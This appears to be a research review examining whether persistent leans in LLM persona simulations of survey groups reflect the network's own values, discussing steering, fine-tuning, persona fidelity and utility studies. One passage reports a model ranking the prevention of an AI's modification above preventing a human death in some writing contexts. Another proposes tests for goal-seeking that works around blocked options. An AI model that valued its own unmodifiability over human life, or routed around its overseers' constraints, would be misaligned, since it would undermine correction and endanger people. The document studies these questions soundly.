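The language of the prompt may also hide information. When prompted in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. The same models distinguished among these countries more often in English, although some of those distinctions may have been wrong.

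### Steering the network's internal activity

Researchers can also try to change a model's answers by altering its internal activity. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned survey topics into short dilemmas with two options. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between, for example, secular and traditional choices, then added a multiple of that difference to its activity while it answered new dilemmas.

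They tested three small models on Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The table shows how far each model was from real Mexicans on the cultural map. The detailed profile described a Mexican's values using survey results from Mexico.

| Model | Default | "Live in Mexico" prompt | Detailed profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.81 | 3.68 | 3.48 | 0.59 |
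| Gemma 3 4B | 3.90 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 1.60 |

Across the four countries, combining the profile with steering closed 77–90% of the distance for Qwen, 24–80% for Gemma and 23–37% for Llama. The researchers chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the real country. The result therefore shows that this method can move Qwen most of the way to Mexico's position on the map, but it doesn't show that Qwen already had information about that position.

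The detailed profiles are better evidence about what the models know. They included, in the prompt, what people in the country think about God, abortion, authority and other survey topics, so ignorance of those views can't explain why Qwen stayed at a distance of 3.48 from Mexico. Qwen made little use of this information when choosing between concrete actions. Some of the information was probably wrong, though. The profile describes the average Mexican as "Not at all happy", which looks like the result of a reversed answer scale.

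The dilemmas may also measure something different from the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers were significantly related to their choices on six of the ten topics. On one of the six, trust in other people, the relationship was the opposite of the one expected.

Steering a model one unit along one axis of the cultural map also moved it 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other, on average. Real countries' positions on the two axes are also correlated (0.474), so some spillover is realistic. But the spillover makes it hard to change a model's views on religion without also changing its views on topics such as protest or homosexuality. Steering also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 60.8% to 53.6% for Gemma, from 73.4% to 70.0% for Qwen and by one point for Llama.

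### Training on a group's answers

If the model lacks knowledge, further training might supply it. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik, the Polish model in their study, on five groups of Americans whose views on the importance of God it had simulated least accurately. The 1,180 training examples paired each group with its most common answers to other survey questions, excluding any about religion. They then tested the model on the question about God again.

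The distance from real answers fell by an average of 16.8% for the five groups. Slovak personas also improved, by 10.4%, while Chinese personas got worse by 50.2%. The training seems to have made nearly all of Bielik's answers more religious, which helped where the model had understated religious belief and hurt in China, where most people are secular. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a general shift of this kind, but they also interpret the improvement in the five groups as cultural knowledge carried over from other topics. Such knowledge should have helped other Americans too, yet six of the 12 remaining American personas improved and six got worse.

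The same procedure failed with the Chinese model Qwen3-4B. After training on the answers of five Chinese groups, its answers for those groups were 13.9% further from the real ones on average. Its American personas improved. Both results concern a single question, so they show what can go wrong with this kind of training but not how often.

Training can also improve a model's answers to individual questions without improving the links between those answers, as happened with the Reddit-trained model that Williams and colleagues compared with persona prompts. The table shows how well each method reproduced the pattern of links in human answers, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

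| Comparison with the human pattern | Individual questions | Questions grouped into 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Reddit posts | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| One random half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Across topics, the trained model lost the pattern entirely. This may be because each group had its own separately trained version, with nothing to keep the versions consistent, whereas all the personas came from a single network. The study used group averages, so it can't show whether an individual simulated person's answers are consistent with each other.

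### Where the knowledge seems to run out

Asking a model to forecast how people would answer can indicate which views it doesn't know, since it doesn't have to play a part. Religion was the easiest subject in Wedgwood and colleagues' study. GPT-5.4's forecasts on religious values were closer to national averages than its persona answers were, by 0.384 of the scale's length. On this subject, the default in persona answers seems to arise largely because the model doesn't express what it knows.

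Errors about trust in institutions seem to come more from missing knowledge. GPT-5.4's forecasts greatly overestimated trust in India, underestimated how high it was in China and placed several low-trust countries too near the middle. Accuracy also improved little on questions about fair elections and holding corrupt officials to account. Models may have been trained on a great deal of text about which countries are religious and much less about how far citizens trust the courts or the civil service.

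Forecasts were also little better than default answers for Great Britain, Canada and the United States. The default answers were probably already closer to these populations, which left less room for improvement. But Qwen's forecasts for all three were worse than its default answers. Its forecasts seem to reflect that these countries differ from its default, but not how they differ.

Models from local developers did not always know local views well. For the three Arab countries, the forecasts of Jais, a small model built for Arabic, were less accurate than its default answers. YandexGPT 5 Lite gained 0.020 when it played Russians, more than GPT-5.4 did, but only 0.010 when it forecast their answers, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.081. A large general model can know more about a country than a small local one and still express less of that knowledge in character.

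The evidence is less clear for opinions about gender. Wedgwood and colleagues found that forecasts improved on some questions about gender roles, while Zahraei and colleagues categorize most of their misrepresented questions under gender equality. The two studies used different countries, questions and models, so both could be right. Williams and colleagues tested only whether models reproduce the links between answers in simulation. A model might still be able to state which opinions tend to go together.

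Asking GPT-5.4 for a forecast instead of a persona's answer closed another 0.042 of a gap of about 0.34. This is a rough minimum for how much unexpressed knowledge contributed to its persona errors on this test, because a better prompt might close more of the gap. Some of the rest comes from missing knowledge, and some could not be closed by any single answer.

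## From a persistent default to the values of the network

If a model's answers lean the same way whoever it plays, it is tempting to conclude that the lean is the model's own. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A persona prompt changes the character that the network plays.
2. Whatever stays the same when the character changes is not due to any one character.
3. A lean in cultural and political answers stays the same when the character changes.
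4. So the lean belongs to the network.

If the argument works, it establishes a network-level property, one that holds whichever character the network plays. This isn't enough to show that the property is a value, because a tendency to choose the second option in a list would pass the same test without being a value.

### Three meanings of a network-level value

The phrase "network-level value" can mean a statistical regularity in a network's outputs, a disposition that shapes its behavior across tasks, or a goal it pursues. A lean toward secular views, for example, is a regularity if simulated Kenyans, Britons and Texans are all less religious than the real ones. It is a disposition if the network, in any of those roles, also tends to recommend the secular school to a parent and give the atheist the better lines in a play. It is a goal if the network, when put in charge of a school's timetable,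 looks for ways around an order to keep morning prayers.

| Meaning | Evidence needed | What persona studies reach |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity in outputs | The same lean across many characters, wordings and answer formats, measured against real groups | They can test this, with mixed results so far |
| Disposition | A lean in one task that predicts behavior in others, across characters | They seldom test it |
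| Goal | Different methods toward the same outcome when something blocks the usual one, even at a cost | They don't test it |

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) applies the dispositional sense to personas. It treats a persona as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that an observer can recognize across conversations. Many characters a model can play may have no such profile. A survey persona described in six words could easily be one of them, and then its answers would not count as values even for the character.

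### Whether the prompt installs the character

A model can fail to adopt the persona in its prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, from lawyers to ghosts. In roles that resemble the ordinary assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, the models typically still identified as an AI while offering, for example, legal advice. If a survey persona fails in this way, the answers stay near the default because the model never adopted the persona, so they are not evidence of what different characters have in common.

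Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, checked for this kind of failure. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had each of six recent models play the main characters from there. The researchers interviewed each character at five points, and a judge model graded the answers against the character's written profile. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100.

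At each important decision, the model also chose again without the profile, given only the character's name, location and factual memories. The judge rated every action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, or cross a line, for example by force or deception. Depending on the model, 80–86% of the characters' actions fell within the range their profiles supported, but so did about 75% of the actions chosen without a profile. Only 7–18% of actions both fitted the profile and differed in strength from the choice made without it.

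A character could also describe itself perfectly and still act like the default. One character's profile put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she scored 100 for traits in every interview. But when her profile called for force, she backed down, as the model did without the profile.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model sets a cautious limit on what its characters do. The default choices support this, since they were weaker than the profile called for at one decision in six and stronger at one in ten. The characters' own actions look more like a pull toward the middle of the scale. They fell short 20% of the time when the profile called for crossing a line, but went further than they should have 33% of the time when it called for yielding. Some of these misses may be the judge's errors, since an error at either end of the scale can only be toward the middle.

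The simulated stories also tended to depart from the originals in the same way. Of the 40 originals, 39 resolved their central conflict, but only seven of the 240 simulated versions ended with a goal achieved. GPT-5.5 showed the same tendency even when its characters had no profiles. Persona research has found little that comes closer to a disposition shared across characters, though this one concerns caution, not politics. The same supporting models narrated events and decided when each story ended, so they may account for part of the pattern.

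A persona prompt therefore does change the character, but it changes what the character says about itself more reliably than what the character does. Survey questions are more like the interviews than the decisions. So the prompt's failure to change the character is a poor explanation for a lean that persists despite a detailed profile, though it is still a good explanation when the profile is only a few words long.

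### Whether the lean stays constant

The argument requires a lean in the same direction for every persona, and default pull doesn't provide one. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time by default. If it doubled the odds of "yes" for every persona, the lean would be constant. But if each persona's answer were a blend of 40% real view and 60% default, as in the earlier invented example, the model would lean toward "yes" for personas whose real rate of "yes" is below 60% and toward "no" for those above it.

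| Real group answering yes | Odds of "yes" doubled | Blend with the 60% default |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 68% |

A constant lean and a pull toward the default give almost the same result for the group at 30%. For the group at 80%, which is already past the default, a constant lean raises the figure further, while a pull toward the default lowers it. A study that simulates only groups on one side of the default therefore can't show which of the two is happening.

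In American politics, the better recent evidence shows little of either. Shor and colleagues' simulated Republicans were too conservative, and Park and colleagues' demographic personas were on average hardly more liberal than the real people. The cultural evidence supports the argument somewhat more, because most of the frontier models that Daryani and colleagues tested erred on average toward self-expression values. But those models were forecasting, not playing characters, and they may not have erred in that direction for every country.

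Explicit ideological labels can move a model's answers across the political compass, which raises another difficulty for the argument. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that ideology measured through prompts is more a product of the interaction than a fixed property of the model. A defender of the argument can reply that the lean may stay constant even when the answers move. In the doubled-odds example, if a label replaces the group at 80% with one at 10%, the model's answer falls 71 points, from 89% to 18%, but is still higher than the new group's 10%. Showing that the lean had gone would require comparing the model's scores with those of real people who fit the label. The effect of the labels does rule out a lean so strong that no prompt can override it.

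### What else the characters have in common

A political or cultural lean that stayed the same across all personas could still come from something other than the network's values. The personas in a typical study share a questionnaire, a language, a chat format and an assumption about who is asking, and any of these could produce the lean.

Recht asks whether silicon samples lack variety because of the model or because of the questions, and the same doubt applies to a cultural or political lean. Forced choices can produce positions that a model wouldn't otherwise take. Didenko and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's questionnaire answers poorly predict its other behavior. In STONIC, a test of openly available models, the median correlation between the values a model expressed on a questionnaire and those in its free-text responses to situations was 0.04. Kovač and colleagues found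 correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and what they did in a donation task.

The questionnaire can't easily explain why models differ, because they all answer the same one. But the argument about values usually concerns a lean that the models share, and the questionnaire could produce that. A stable ranking like GYROval's doesn't rule this out, because the ranking would stay the same if the questions pushed every model toward the secular option by the same amount. Rozado's finding that assistants also lean left in free-form writing is better evidence against this explanation.

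The shared lean might also come from the network's own beliefs about what people say, rather than from a preference. For example, a network that overestimates how many people accept abortion will make many of its characters too accepting of it, even if the network doesn't favor that view.

Third-person forecasts help to separate mistaken beliefs from preferences. GPT-5.4's forecasts were more accurate than its persona answers, so mistaken beliefs can't account for all of its errors. Another check is to put the survey figures in the prompt. In Dang and colleagues' test, small models given these figures were still far from Mexico's position. That doesn't establish a preference, however, because a model may just be bad at turning a table of national opinion into one person's choice.

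### The assistant behind the other characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reject the idea of looking for the network's own views behind its characters. They distinguish the simulator, which is the network plus the procedure that picks its words, from the characters it produces. In a game of 20 questions, for example, a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it, whereas a model can play without choosing an object, as long as each answer fits the ones it has already given. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object.

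On this view, the network never settles on one character either. It keeps a range of possible characters, which the conversation narrows. A character can seem to have preferences, but the simulator has none, and there is no authentic voice behind the roles. Shanahan and colleagues call this "role-play all the way down". A persistent lean could then come from the trained assistant, itself one more character, whose traits still appear when the network plays others.

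Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, so their claim does not automatically cover a network that post-training has changed. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe that change mathematically. Let u be the next utterance, c the conversation so far and z the speaker's state, including personality, beliefs and goals. Human dialogue, which a base model learns to imitate, is a mixture over possible speakers:

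p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The term p(z | c) is the probability of each kind of speaker, z, given the conversation, c. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the personality part of z largely independent of c, so that nearly the same speaker appears in every context. In their tests, human replies were about as predictable to base models as the models' own replies, but much less predictable to post-trained models than those models' own. This is consistent with a single dominant speaker, but it is evidence about language, not values.

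*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters before post-training, which then selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Several findings support this. Lu and colleagues compared the models' internal activity across roles and found that the main difference ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default assistant close to the reviewer and consultant end. They found almost the same dimensions in the base version of Google's Gemma 2, before post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained on stories, the assistant took on traits mostly from characters who resembled it. Sarcastic characters influenced it more when researchers prompted it to be sarcastic.

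There is also some direct evidence that the assistant's traits persist when a model takes on a persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, reply to emotional messages as itself and as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They also had it write short stories. They broke down its internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable concept or behavior. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the assistant and from each persona. In the stories, features for the assistant's traits and identity were active at most 2.2% of the time, with one exception.

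A defender of the argument could accept that the lean comes from the assistant. If the assistant's features appear in every character the network plays, so does its lean, and it hardly matters whether we attribute the lean to a character or to the network. The stories weaken this reply, because the same network wrote characters in whom those features were nearly absent. A lean that depended on them would appear in chat role-play but not in every character. However, Danilov and colleagues didn't measure opinions. Their personas also had a user to respond to and the story characters didn't, so part of the difference may come from having someone to comfort.

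Marks and colleagues report a result that supports the argument. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user wants help with a harmless probability problem, and if it lands tails, with poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was completing the user's message rather than writing as the assistant. Across 50 versions with different tasks and sides of the coin, it assigned more probability to the outcome that led to the task the assistant prefers. The base model usually assigned each outcome a probability near 50%.

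A belief about people's opinions can't explain this preference, because a coin has no opinions. The preference extended beyond the assistant's own lines, and its absence from the base model suggests that later training created it. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations: the network has taken on the assistant's preferences, the assistant's traits carry over into everything the network writes, or the network has learned to predict stories that go the way the assistant would like. All three make the lean a network-level regularity, but only the first makes it the network's own preference. They also note that outside a chat, post-trained models usually write much like base models, which counts against an independent agent behind the text. Their experiment compared strongly preferred tasks with strongly dispreferred ones, so it doesn't show that a mild political lean would spread the same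 way.

### Coherent preferences and changing contexts

The best-known case for values in a stronger sense comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. From the choices, they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

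P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the preferred outcome 84% of the time.

The larger models fitted such a formula well, whereas a model that answered at random would fit it badly. In fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes did they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The models' preferences on 150 American policies clustered closely together. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

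This is better evidence for a disposition than a questionnaire score, because choices in one format predicted choices in another. But the models were answering as their default character. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate American politicians, the politicians' estimated utilities divided clearly between left and right. One network can therefore produce several distinct sets of preferences, so finding a coherent set does not show that it belongs to the network. Naming a painting in a reply also does not amount to pursuing a goal.

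Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task given. The overall rankings were nearly the same in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96. Yet 61% of outcomes, averaged over the models, changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

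Exchange rates between outcomes also changed across the five contexts. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This overstates the usual change because it compares the two extremes; on average, the rates in two contexts differed by a factor of 1.55. The rates are also ratios of utilities measured from a zero point, so they become very unstable when an outcome's utility is close to zero.

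Both sets of findings can be right, because much of the stable ranking consists of comparisons on which almost any character would agree, such as nuclear war against a small debt. Stability in these comparisons shows little about what is distinctive in a network. Rankings shifted more between contexts within categories where people disagree more, such as animal welfare and human life. Political opinions seem closer to these categories.

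However, a model that reaches a different verdict in a Reddit post does not necessarily have a different preference, just as a speechwriter can write for two parties without changing their own views. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in what the model infers the user expects.

Their study also complicates the idea of a default. In a separate comparison of 15 countries, all five models favored the richer countries of the Global North more when given no task than on average across the contexts. A bare question is also a context, and sometimes an unusual one, so a researcher who measures default pull from that baseline alone may be measuring movement toward how a model answers bare questions.

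### Three hard cases

A base model trained only on the archive of one conservative newspaper would make editors, letter writers and even socialists talk the way they do in that newspaper. The lean would be the same for every character, so the argument from a persistent default would attribute it to the network. But the network would only be predicting its text accurately, and in Shanahan and colleagues' view, it would have no preferences at all.

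The origin of the lean doesn't settle whether it is one of the network's values, because people also get many of their values from their surroundings as they grow up. The network's behavior is a better guide. If it also favors the newspaper's policies when it drafts a budget or advises a voter, it has a disposition in the ordinary sense. Accurate prediction gives us no reason to expect that it would pursue those policies against resistance. Real base models resemble this network to some degree, because their training text, though vast, represents some people far better than others.

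A network might forecast every group's answers correctly but still play all of them as slightly too liberal. Because the forecasts are correct, the slant must arise when the network speaks for the groups. The assistant's own values may be influencing the answers, or post-training may have made certain answers harder to give in the first person. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can test the network where that difficulty doesn't apply, by having it write the same people as characters in a story or make decisions as them instead of answering questions.

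A third network answers as a secular liberal in English and as a religious conservative in Arabic, whichever character it plays. Neither lean holds across the whole network, so the argument works only within a single language. The network may still follow one constant rule, such as agreeing with whoever usually writes in the language of the question. That rule would be a property of the network, but it would reflect a belief about the audience more than a commitment to either side. The models tested so far are much closer to having one default, since changing only the language moved their answers fairly little in Wedgwood and colleagues' study and in GYROval.

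### A design that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test a model whose base and post-trained versions have both been released, using contested questions from good surveys. Some of the surveyed groups should lean the same way as the model's default but more strongly, so that a constant lean and a pull toward the default predict different errors. The model would answer each question without a persona, with a persona prompt, as a character in a story, and as a forecaster predicting the group's answers. The researcher would also reverse the wording and the option order, repeat the test in several languages, and include the correct survey figures in some prompts.

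| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The prompt fails to install the character | The lean disappears once interviews confirm that the character is present |
| The questionnaire creates the lean | The lean changes direction with the wording or option order, or is missing from free text |
| The network has a mistaken belief | Forecasts contain the same error, and the correct figures remove it |
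| The assistant shows through | Persona answers lean, but story characters and the base model don't |
| The network has a disposition | The lean survives all these changes and predicts choices in other tasks |
| The network pursues a goal | Characters also find new ways to the same outcome, at a cost to their assigned task |

Steering is another way to test whether the assistant persona causes the political lean. Lu and colleagues made models adopt roles more fully by shifting their internal activity slightly away from what is typical of the assistant. If the assistant persona causes the lean, the lean should shrink as the shift grows. The shift would have to stay small, because larger ones made the models theatrical and mystical whatever the role.

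A political version of the coin experiment would help separate a model's preferences from its beliefs about public opinion. The coin would decide which of two equally popular policies becomes law, and the researcher would compare the probabilities that the base and post-trained versions assign to heads and tails. Swapping the policies between heads and tails would cancel out any preference for one side of the coin.

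The base model's incoherent answers can hide a lean, which complicates comparisons with it. The researcher could estimate this noise by including questions whose answers are stated in the character's description and counting how often each version of the model gets them right. The test also needs many questions. If the error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, the average over 100 independent questions has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 points. That is enough to detect a lean of five points but not one of two. Because political questions overlap heavily, the test would need more than 100 of them to reach this precision.

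Testing for a goal requires more than survey answers. A researcher could give a model a job, such as allocating a town's budget, and have it play officials from different parties. In some runs, the researcher would block the option the model's default favors or make it expensive. If left-wing and right-wing officials alike kept finding indirect ways to fund the same program, neither their politics nor the wording of a survey question could explain it. The researcher would still have to run the same officials as story characters and in the base model, because an assistant with a goal could be playing all of them.
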